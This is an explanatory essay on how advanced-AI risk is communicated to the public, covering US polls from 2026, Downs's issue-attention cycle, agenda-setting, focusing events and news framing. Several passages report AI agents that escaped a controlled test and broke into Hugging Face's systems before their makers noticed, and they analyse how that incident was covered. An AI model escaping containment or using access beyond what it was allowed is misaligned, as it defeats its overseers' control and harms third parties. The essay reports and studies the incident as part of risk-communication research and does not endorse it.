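# Communicating the Risks of Advanced AI to the General Public

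## What the public thinks of AI risk, and what risk communication is for

Risk communication is the exchange of information about a danger between the people who study or manage it and the people it may harm. The field took shape around nuclear power, industrial chemicals and disease. In recent years researchers, campaigners and some artificial intelligence (AI) companies have attempted something similar for advanced AI. They focus on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse or through systems that people cannot control. Existential risk is the possibility of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently remove its control over its future. Most people hear about these risks mixed in with news of harms that AI already causes or that many expect soon, such as lost jobs, fraud, bias and harm to children.

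The simplest warning is that someone with hostile aims could misuse a capable AI system to do damage they could not do alone. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a survey group at the University of Maryland, gave respondents two examples: taking down energy grids and taking control of military weapons systems. Other warnings are about losing control of the systems themselves. Companies now build AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and an agent may do its task in ways its makers did not intend and do not notice in time. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarising the developers' warnings in September 2026, described the more immediate danger as handing decisions to systems whose actions people cannot steer. For example, OpenAI disclosed that summer that its agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems before either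 company knew. The extinction warning applies the same reasoning to systems more capable than people. If such systems pursued goals incompatible with human survival, people might have no way left to stop them.

Many of those who issue the warnings work in the industry. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More warnings followed in September 2026. An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Politicians as far apart as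 Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon asked for federal action, while President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Other critics include some campaigners who would rather lead with present harms, and people who think that talk of extinction misleads the public about what AI can do.

### Concern, salience and mobilisation

Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks them about AI. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things they care about. The best measure of salience is a question that names no issue, such as Gallup's long-running question about the country's most important problem. Mobilisation is people acting on a concern, such as by signing petitions, writing to politicians, voting or protesting.

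Denise, an invented poll respondent, runs the front office of a dental practice in Ohio. When a pollster asks how concerned she is that AI could threaten human survival, she answers "somewhat concerned" and means it. Reading about the agents that got out of their test bothered her. But if the pollster had opened by asking what the government should deal with first, she would have talked about her rent and her mother's insurance, and AI would not have crossed her mind. Although the pollster counts her in the concerned majority, she has not signed a petition or contacted her representative in Congress. She does not know where her representative stands on the issue and will choose a candidate on other grounds.

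Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, a US magazine, ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% (rounding makes this inexact) who both expect extinction and rank AI in their top two, so most of the voters who rank AI that highly seem to have some other reason. The poll doesn't show that the quarter "don't care", because voters could list only two issues, and someone who would have put AI third still cares about it.

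People express more concern about AI when they don't have to choose it over other issues. In May 2026 Fox News asked voters how urgent it was for the government to address AI regulation, and 40% said extremely urgent and 37% very urgent. These answers are compatible with the 6% who named AI as a top issue, because respondents can call AI regulation urgent without leaving out inflation or health care.

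Chapman University's annual survey of American fears falls in between, because it ranks AI against other things but supplies the list. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that in the 2026 edition, conducted in spring, AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, both above climate change. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do year after year. This kind of ranking measures how frightening people find AI when reminded of it, not how often they think of it on their own.

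Polls measure mobilisation least well, because saying you would act is easier than acting. But people interviewed for polls sometimes explain why they don't act. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed for its September poll, mentioned the *Terminator* films and expects driverless trucks to run day and night on the interstate he works. He said of AI's course, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (AP, via Boston 25 News).

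### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Several organisations polled Americans within weeks of the September warnings, so the results reflect opinion just after the public had heard a good deal about AI risk. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

That poll surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 points. The Straits Times reported that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. More respondents thought slowing AI development would be a good thing (55%) than a bad thing (13%). The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society reached 39%, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March, but the rise from 36% in August is no larger than the margin of error.

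Many Americans were concerned about AI's threat to humanity before the warnings of September 2026. In May 2023, 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that worry had risen since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives.

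The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

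Different pollsters find the same order for those two worries. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, asked respondents to choose between them. 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. This matters to communicators because the extinction warning rests mainly on loss of control, which fewer people put first.

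In October, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked Americans to rate the risk of possible consequences of AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a "high risk" that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, 54% that it would increase economic inequality, and 33% that it would cause human extinction.

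### Why the figures differ so much

Poll estimates of how many Americans fear extinction by AI vary widely. Public First, a London research firm, asked 2,064 US adults about the risk in an online poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September, with answers on a scale that ran up to near certainty. The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported the results. The table compares them with those of other polls.

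| Poll | What the respondent agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First, in The Blaze, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very concerned, same question | 38% |
| Public First, in The Blaze, September 2026 | At least a significant risk | 37% |
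| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in ABC News, October 2026 | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, in Jain, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First, in The Blaze, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Most of the range from 17% to 73% comes from two of the pollster's choices, how to word the question and which answers to count as concern when reporting. Sampling error cannot explain it, since the margins in polls of this size are about 3 points. If a question says "could potentially threaten", a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say she is concerned, whereas "likely" implies something more like even odds. Quinnipiac's 73% includes 35% who were only "somewhat concerned", and without them its figure falls to within a few points of Public First's and ABC's. Once these choices are taken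 into account, the polls agree fairly well that something like a third of Americans hold the fear strongly and another quarter to a third hold it mildly.

Offering a middle option also changes how people answer the broader question of whether AI is good or bad. In the ABC poll, 57% said bad and 42% said good, with almost nobody in between. When Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that option and 39% said it does more harm than good. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens about AI's impact on the country over the next decade, and 42% expected it to be negative and 17% positive. So when people can avoid taking sides, more optimists than pessimists do. The optimists probably hold their view less strongly. In the ABC poll,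 only 2% called AI "extremely" good for society, while 17% called it extremely bad.

Answers also depend on whether the question is about society or the respondent's own life. In the ABC poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 49% thought it was bad for them personally. On jobs, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 71% in an August 2025 poll were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% in a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about their own household. The two jobs polls were taken nearly a year apart, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

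Answers to policy questions depend heavily on the alternatives offered. When Reuters/Ipsos asked respondents to choose between developing AI safely and responsibly and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. When AP-NORC asked people to rate goals separately, slightly under half called competing with China highly important. The China argument looks weak only in the forced choice. Support for a pause also varies with the options. Public First found 48% for pausing development and 31% for carrying on. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Both supporters and opponents of a halt could cite either poll.

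Question order also has an effect. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) cautions that question wording and order can influence results. Five minutes of questions about hacking and unemployment can change how a respondent answers the next one. Some polls also ask respondents to choose from a list that includes other dangers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens chose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war. Someone may think AI is dangerous and still not choose it as one of the three.

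Polls outside the United States have mostly found similar levels of worry. Public First also put its questions to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, France and Canada. In all six countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, and between 45% and 51% favoured a pause, according to the Ukrainian report Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Americans stood out in that 17% thought destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12%. In Australia, Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reported that almost two-thirds think AI is moving too fast, and that the leading worries are jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. The organisation campaigns for regulation, and its summary overstates the concern by saying that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, when the figure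 it gives is 46%.

### To inform, to persuade or to mobilise

Majorities already say they are worried about AI. Whether the work of warning the public is nearly done or has hardly started depends on what the communicator is trying to achieve.

A communicator may want to inform a decision. People make choices that bear on AI, such as which law to support or what trade to train for, and she wants them to understand enough to choose well by their own standards, whatever they decide. The Program for Public Consultation takes roughly this approach when it briefs respondents on the benefits of AI and the concerns about it before asking what they think. Or she may want to persuade the audience of a particular conclusion, such as that governments should treat extinction as a priority, or that extinction is a distraction from fraud and discrimination. Or she may want to mobilise people, in which case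 she seeks agreement so that some of those who agree will act, for example by writing a letter or attending an event.

Risk communicators took a long time to sort out these aims. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the field's first twenty years. Practitioners started out believing that they only had to get the numbers right, without involving the public. When the public objected, they handed over the numbers, and when that failed, they explained what the numbers meant. Next they compared the risks with ones people had accepted before, then argued that the benefits made the risks worth taking. Then they tried courtesy, thinking that people had resented how they were addressed more than what they were told. Eventually they came to treat the public as partners, with knowledge of their own and a say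 in the decision. Each stage adds to the earlier ones, since partners still need the right numbers and someone to explain them.

Advanced AI fits this history awkwardly from the first stage. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from past records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is one informed person's judgement, which other informed people reject. Reporting such numbers honestly therefore means reporting the disagreement too. In the disputes over nuclear power and chemicals, experts were often trying to calm a public they thought too frightened, whereas those who warn about AI mostly think the public is not frightened enough. Both groups face the temptation to treat every difference of opinion as a gap in the audience's knowledge. Researchers have at least begun to ask about partnership. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes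 on AI* (2026) covers people's willingness to engage with the science and whether they feel that they influence AI's development.

Whether a message "works" depends on its aim. Suppose a campaign shows a short film about AI extinction to a thousand people and a film about gardening to another thousand. Afterwards, 70% of the AI film's viewers say they are concerned about extinction, compared with 60% of the gardening film's viewers. Both groups do equally badly on a quiz about what proposed AI laws would do, and four people from each group write to Congress.

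A persuader should be delighted, because ten points is a large shift for a short film, though she would want to survey viewers again in a month to check that it lasted. An organiser would have wasted her money. A communicator who set out to inform people would have done worse than that, because the film made them more worried without making them better able to judge what to do. Critics who think the extinction scenario far-fetched would say the film did harm.

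A message can also fail by the persuader's measure and still do what an informer or an organiser wants. A balanced briefing might inform people but leave average concern unchanged, because some learned that a danger was closer than they had thought and others learned that it was more remote. An appeal that bores or annoys nearly everyone can work for an organiser if 2% of the audience write to their representatives, since legislators see the letters but not the average viewer's reaction.

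## Why public attention to an issue rises and fades

Public concern about an issue can rise or fall within months while the problem itself hardly changes. At the end of the 1960s, for example, Americans became far more interested in pollution, although the air and water had not worsened nearly as fast. In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that public attention to most domestic problems goes through five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle.

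During the pre-problem stage, conditions may already be bad and some experts alarmed, but most people have not noticed. Then a dramatic event, such as the city riots of 1965 to 1967, leads to what Downs called "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". Politicians feel pressure to say that the country can fix the problem soon, and the public shares their confidence. In the third stage, people gradually learn how much money a solution would take and what people would have to give up, because many problems come from arrangements that somebody enjoys. For example, millions of people want to drive even though cars cause smog and congestion.

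Interest then declines, so gradually that it is hard to say when the fourth stage begins. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By this time a newer problem has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery. In the fifth stage, which Downs called post-problem, the issue returns to the news only occasionally. It still gets more attention on average than it did at the start, partly because most of the agencies and programmes the government set up when interest was highest survive.

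Downs thought that only some problems follow this course, and that these generally share three features. First, a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, suffers from the problem much more than the majority does. Second, the social arrangements behind the problem bring large benefits to most people or to a powerful few. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. For example, nightly television pictures of the riots held people's attention, but interest in the problems behind them dropped sharply once the riots, or at least the pictures, stopped.

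Downs relied on his own observation and did no counting. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, sorted by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the height of public concern. Activity then fell, but not to its old level. In the five areas they compared, it averaged 66% more after the peak decade than before. This figure is generous because the comparison leaves out housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but had about as much activity in later decades as in the 1930s. The
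general finding still agrees with Downs that a short burst of attention can leave behind an agency that lasts for decades.

### News coverage and sudden events

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. Downs's issue-attention cycle describes how attention to one problem changes over the years, whereas agenda-setting researchers ask why people rank one problem above another at a given time. They do not claim that the news changes anyone's opinion about those problems. A reader may disagree with every editorial on immigration and still come to think that immigration is very important.

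The classic test is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also measured how prominently nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasters serving the town covered each issue. The correlation between the voters' priorities and the coverage was 0.967, where 1 would be an exact match. Among voters who leaned towards a candidate, priorities usually matched the news as a whole better than the news about that candidate, which suggests that these voters were not just picking out what suited them.

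McCombs and Shaw said that this did not prove the news was the cause. The correlation covers only a handful of issues, and it compares the town's voters as a group with the media as a group. Editors might also have been following their readers, although five of the nine outlets were national and none was based in Chapel Hill. It is harder to rule out that voters and editors were both reacting to the same events, including a war and considerable public disorder. Later studies have mostly found weaker but still substantial correlations. For the 1960s as a whole, news magazine coverage and answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem correlated at 0.78.

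A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the public agenda. It can set off the alarmed discovery in Downs's second stage, but it is a single event, separate from the cycle of attention that follows. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at virtually the same time. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater future harm, and the harm must be concentrated, or potentially concentrated, on a particular place or community. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will have much effect.

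Some events have changed policy a great deal. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the next year, and the attacks of September 11 changed aviation security around the world. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated their field, and that interest groups often worked to widen or contain the debate afterwards. School shootings in the United States, however, get enormous attention but seldom change policy, because each side uses them to argue for the explanation it already held. DeLeo and colleagues note that a single event rarely leads to change. Policymakers more often act after several events have exposed the same failure.

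Slow crises don't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even Covid-19 was not one, despite the attention it got, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm built up over months in many places. Much of what people fear from AI, such as gradual job losses or a growing habit of leaving decisions to machines, would also arrive slowly, with no single moment to alarm the public.

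### Whether worry runs out

Downs thought that new problems push old ones out of the public's attention. The psychologist Elke Weber made a stronger claim in 2006 with the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. If this is right, every campaign about AI competes with campaigns about war or the climate for the public's limited capacity for worry.

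Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched the internet less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". This seemed to support the hypothesis, but people who stop looking something up may be as worried about it as before. The Covid-19 pandemic offered a better test because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. A 2023 study by Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, distinguished worry from attention. It found that attention to climate change dropped as attention to Covid-19 rose, but worry did not follow the same pattern, and people who worried more about the virus tended to worry more about the climate as well.

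The evidence favours a finite pool of attention over a finite pool of worry. It covers only climate change and a pandemic, but the distinction helps explain the polls on AI. People can tell a pollster that they worry about AI without worrying less about anything else, but time spent reading about it is time not spent on something else, and ranking it among the two or three things they want the government to deal with pushes another issue off that list.

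### From the extinction statement to the summer of 2026

The May 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans surveyed in the group's first poll agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The group then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers.

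In the second sample, 31% disagreed. Of these, 36% said that other problems were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change. Younger people who disagreed gave this reason more often than older ones (43% against 28%). Another 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, while 22% said it was not a threat yet. One respondent in the last group remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

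The 36% is a share of the people who disagreed, or about 11% of everyone in the sample. The statement's wording also encouraged the objection. If it had not mentioned nuclear war, fewer people would have replied, as one did, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities points out that someone who rejects the comparison may still support action on AI. Such a person can be quite worried about AI and disagree only with how the statement ranks it.

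Internet searches are a better sign of public attention than survey answers, because people search without a pollster's prompting, while agreeing with a survey statement takes no effort. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper led by the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared search trends with the main events since 2023. They consider the CAIS statement the most successful effort so far to draw public and media attention to extinction risk. Yet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the statement, after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and after the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots.

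The jump may look larger than it was, because search charts usually show each week as a share of the busiest week, which makes everything before a large spike look flat. The timing alone cannot prove that the suicide stories caused the searches. The result also suits Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to lead with jobs and children, the themes that did best in their own message test. Even so, few people seem to have searched for what the law could do about AI after the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about human extinction. More did so in the weeks when the news was about a few bereaved families.

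The next large test of public attention came in July 2026, with a break-in to the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and some days later OpenAI found that its own escaped agents had probably carried it out.

The incident meets most of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, the harm fell mainly on one company, and it suggested that much worse could happen. It fits less well on timing, because the story came out in instalments over several weeks, so people did not all learn of it at once. It also produced no pictures comparable to an oil-covered coastline. The resignation at Anthropic and the calls from AI companies for a slowdown, which most Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed, came in September. Together, these events are more like the series that DeLeo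 and colleagues say tends to precede policy change.

### One per cent

Despite all this news, hardly any Americans named AI when a pollster let them choose the subject. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks what people name, in their own words, as the country's most important problem. In both August and September 2026, 1% of respondents gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology". In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. That same month, almost three-quarters of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac polls said they were worried about AI.

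The 1% is also not clearly a rise, so it is weak evidence that the Hugging Face incident had even a small effect. Technology was below half a per cent in July, but it was at 1% in April and, according to tables from Gallup (2026), in December 2025. Gallup interviews about a thousand people a month, so 1% is about ten people, and a few different answers would be enough to move the figure from below half a per cent to 1%.

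Gallup's September figure, the latest as of early October, is too early to show the full effect of that month's warnings, because interviewing began on September 1 and most of the warnings came later. October's survey will be the first conducted entirely after them.

An open question can also miss real concern about AI. Gallup sorts answers under headings, so it may count someone who says "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment. This cannot have hidden much concern, since unemployment and jobs together also came to 1% in September. More people worried about AI could be among the 30% who named the government, if some of them meant that Washington lets technology companies do as they please. The heading that covers AI could also overstate concern, because it would include complaints about smartphones or social media.

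The wording matters more, because Gallup asks about the most important problem facing the country "today". A person who thinks AI might kill everyone in ten years can honestly answer "inflation", so the question tends to understate concern about future risks. Most people also name only one or two problems, so Gallup's table, like The Argument's poll, leaves out people who rank AI fourth, even though they might well vote for a candidate who promised to regulate it.

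In September 2026 pollution and climate change together also stood at 1% in Gallup's table, more than fifty years after Downs used the environment as his example. Yet the United States still has an environmental agency, a large body of environmental law and many organisations that campaign on the subject. A low rank therefore means that few people have an issue at the front of their minds, but the issue may still carry political weight. However, these environmental institutions grew up during a period of intense public attention, which AI has not yet had by Gallup's measure.

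### Whether attention to AI would last

Suppose that AI does rise to the top of the public's concerns. Downs's three features give some idea of whether it would stay there.

So far AI fits the first of them, an unequal share of the suffering. The people whom AI has seriously hurt are a small minority, and nobody has yet suffered from the catastrophe that the extinction warnings describe. Wide job losses could change this, because a problem that reaches most households can hold attention for years. In every monthly Gallup survey from March 2008 to August 2013, more than half of Americans named an economic problem. Their attention lasted because they were reminded of the trouble whenever they looked at their bank balance or heard that a neighbour had lost his job. AI does not yet give most people such reminders. About half of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in June 2026 that they were worried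 about their own household's jobs, but they were worried about future losses. If the losses did come on that scale, much of the attention would go to unemployment, and people might say "the economy" to Gallup without mentioning AI.

AI also fits Downs's description of a problem whose causes benefit other people. Many people use AI at work or at home, investors have put large sums into it, and Trippenbach and colleagues describe new political funds that aim to elect American legislators who will avoid regulating it. Because of these benefits, the third stage of the cycle, the discovery of the cost, could do the most damage to support for a slowdown. Most respondents to Reuters/Ipsos thought slowing AI development would be good, but they were not told what they would have to give up. Most respondents to CBS News thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, so some people must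 hold both views and have not yet had to choose between them.

Downs thought public attention to the environment would fade more slowly than attention to other issues, partly because people could blame pollution on a small group of rich and powerful companies. People could likewise blame the risks of AI on the handful of companies that build the most capable systems, whose own executives have said in public that the work is dangerous. A solution would still require sacrifices, but having someone to blame lets people believe for longer that others will make them.

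AI seems to differ most from issues that fade on the third feature, because it is exciting in itself. Most people already know films about machines that turn on their makers, and a program that breaks out of a test makes a better story than a shortage of buses. If incidents keep happening, each one can renew attention before it is gone, but people may also get bored of them. The public lost interest in the riots of the 1960s when television stopped showing them, and Downs gave boredom as one of the reasons interest declines. The fifth escape of an AI agent will probably need to do more harm than the first to get the same coverage.

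Data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, could also keep attention up, because they remain after the reporters have left. People who live nearby see them, hear them and may blame them for their electricity bills. In the October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, most Americans opposed building more of them. However, only a minority lives close to one, and those neighbours usually want their council to provide a quieter site or cheaper power. Downs noted that parts of an old problem can become attached to a new one that people care about more. Catastrophic AI risk might get attention in this way, as a lesser part of an argument about jobs or electricity, but the people warning about it would then have little control over what the argument was about.

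Downs observed that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes notice than afterwards. Poverty and malnutrition in the United States, for example, had been more severe when few people discussed them. With AI the order may be reversed, because companies go on building more capable systems whether or not the public is paying attention. This difference may matter more than any of the features above. The problem will be larger each time public interest returns if those who warn of catastrophe are right. If the sceptics are right, fewer and fewer events will revive that interest.

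## How news stories and explanations frame AI

A sudden event can make people pay attention to AI, but they still have to work out what the event was about. News stories help them do this by framing it. The communication scholar Robert Entman's influential 1993 definition describes framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy.

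Suppose a bank's AI system turns down unusually many loan applicants from poor districts. One reporter writes about discrimination (the problem), decades of unequal lending in the bank's data (the cause), a bank that has wronged its customers (the judgement) and a law requiring audits (the remedy). Another writes about faulty software that a supplier should fix. Both reports can be accurate. Many stories offer only a problem and perhaps a cause, and readers supply the rest.

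Researchers distinguish equivalence frames from emphasis frames. An equivalence frame puts the same information in different words. "AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone" and "humanity has a 95% chance of surviving AI" express the same estimate, though the first will probably worry people more. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested the effect of such wording by asking people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most preferred a programme that was certain to save 200 over a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the same programme as certain to result in 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble.

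An emphasis frame draws attention to one part of a subject and away from others. An article about AI might, for example, focus on jobs and say little about hacking. Most news framing is of this kind. Two articles with different emphases contain different facts, so a reader who reacts differently to them has not necessarily made a mistake.

Emphasis is harder to tell apart from plain information. An article reporting that AI agents broke out of a test gives new information to someone who hadn't heard about it. Denise, the invented poll respondent, already knew, but the article may lead her to give that fact more weight when she considers whether AI companies need inspectors. Real articles usually both inform readers and shift emphasis, as do most texts in framing experiments. When a long article changes readers' minds, they may be responding more to what they learned than to the emphasis.

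### One incident, four stories

The news story openings in this table are invented, but a reporter could have written any of them about the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Frame | How the story might open | Problem and cause | Judgement and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company drama | "OpenAI faces awkward questions after its own agents turned out to be the burglars." | A famous company is in trouble because its managers slipped up. | The managers were careless and should apologise or resign. |
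| Race with China | "American AI can now break into a company's computers on its own. Beijing will want the same." | The United States could lose its lead in a powerful technology because rivals are catching up. | Falling behind would be irresponsible, so build faster and guard the secrets. |
| Science fiction | "They were supposed to stay in the box. The machines had other ideas." | AI has turned on its makers because it has a will of its own. | The makers were arrogant, and someone should pull the plug. |
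| Product safety | "A company tested a hazardous product, and the containment failed." | Another business suffered damage because the safeguards were too weak. | The company owed others more care, and the law should require inspections. |

A story that frames an AI incident as one company's failure leaves out whether the same thing could happen at other developers, which matters more to the public than which company looks bad. Editors like this framing because it has well-known characters. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), by the media-monitoring firm Carma, reported that OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies in 12,000 articles from 2025, while Anthropic received 4%.

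The China story leaves out that the agents were outside their owner's control. A country gains little by building such systems faster if it cannot direct them. The science fiction story leaves out the people who set the agents' task and designed the test, and it gives the agents a motive that readers cannot check. It also leaves readers with nothing to do, because few people can shut down anything at OpenAI.

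Framing the incident as a product safety problem makes it look like something regulators already know how to handle. But ordinary faulty products don't escape from a laboratory on their own, and a story that treats the escape as an ordinary defect leaves out whether repairs will keep working as the systems become more capable. People who fear extinction will find this frame too mild, while its mildness may appeal to people who think that fear is absurd.

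### How much of the news is about catastrophe

Extinction and loss of control made up a small part of the news about AI up to late 2024. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm or danger from AI, 7.24% mentioned existential risks, a category that included human extinction, loss of control and AI acting against human interests. By comparison, 50.6% mentioned risks to society, such as lost jobs and election misinformation, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights problems, such as breaches of privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared somewhat more often in Europe and the Middle East (9%) and least often in Africa.

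The 7.24% is a share of only the articles that reported something bad. The share of all 42,853 articles about AI that Allaham and colleagues collected is about 3%. Both figures are approximate, because the researchers used an AI model to sort the harms, and it put about 15% of the 1,060 harms they had also sorted by hand in a plainly wrong category. They also failed to collect most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so newspapers that depend on subscribers are probably underrepresented. The count stops well before the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings of September 2026, which must have raised the share for a time.

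The result also depends on how researchers define the categories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a different list of risks to classify articles from six countries. Of the American articles about AI's harms, 20% fell under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This category includes extinction, which right-leaning outlets tended to write about, and chatbots with weak safeguards, which left-leaning outlets covered more. People could therefore cite the same study to say that a fifth of this coverage concerns AI safety or that far less of it concerns extinction.

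Some critics think the press has spread panic about AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a writer who had earlier published a book on coverage of technology companies calls the panic over AI "so much more extreme" than the one over social media. The counts suggest that extinction did not dominate the news by volume. But a few frightening stories can stay in people's minds longer than many dull ones, so the critics could be right about the effect on readers.

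Studies of tone have mostly found the leading newspapers fairly restrained. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and found a cautious tone and more interest in everyday uses than in speculation about the future. The articles date from mid-2021 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of one American, one Dutch and one Brazilian newspaper up to September 2023. It also found less hype than critics had assumed, and a recurring idea that AI is bound to come but nobody knows how it will turn out.

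These studies give little evidence on whether reporters sensationalise the extinction warning or treat it as a joke. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* criticises "plenty of sensationalist coverage focused on killer robots", but this is an observer's impression, not a count. Allaham and colleagues recorded whether an article reported a risk, which doesn't show whether the article treated that risk seriously or sensationally. A useful next study would count how many articles treat extinction as a joke, how many treat it as a forecast and how many explain the argument that AI could cause it.

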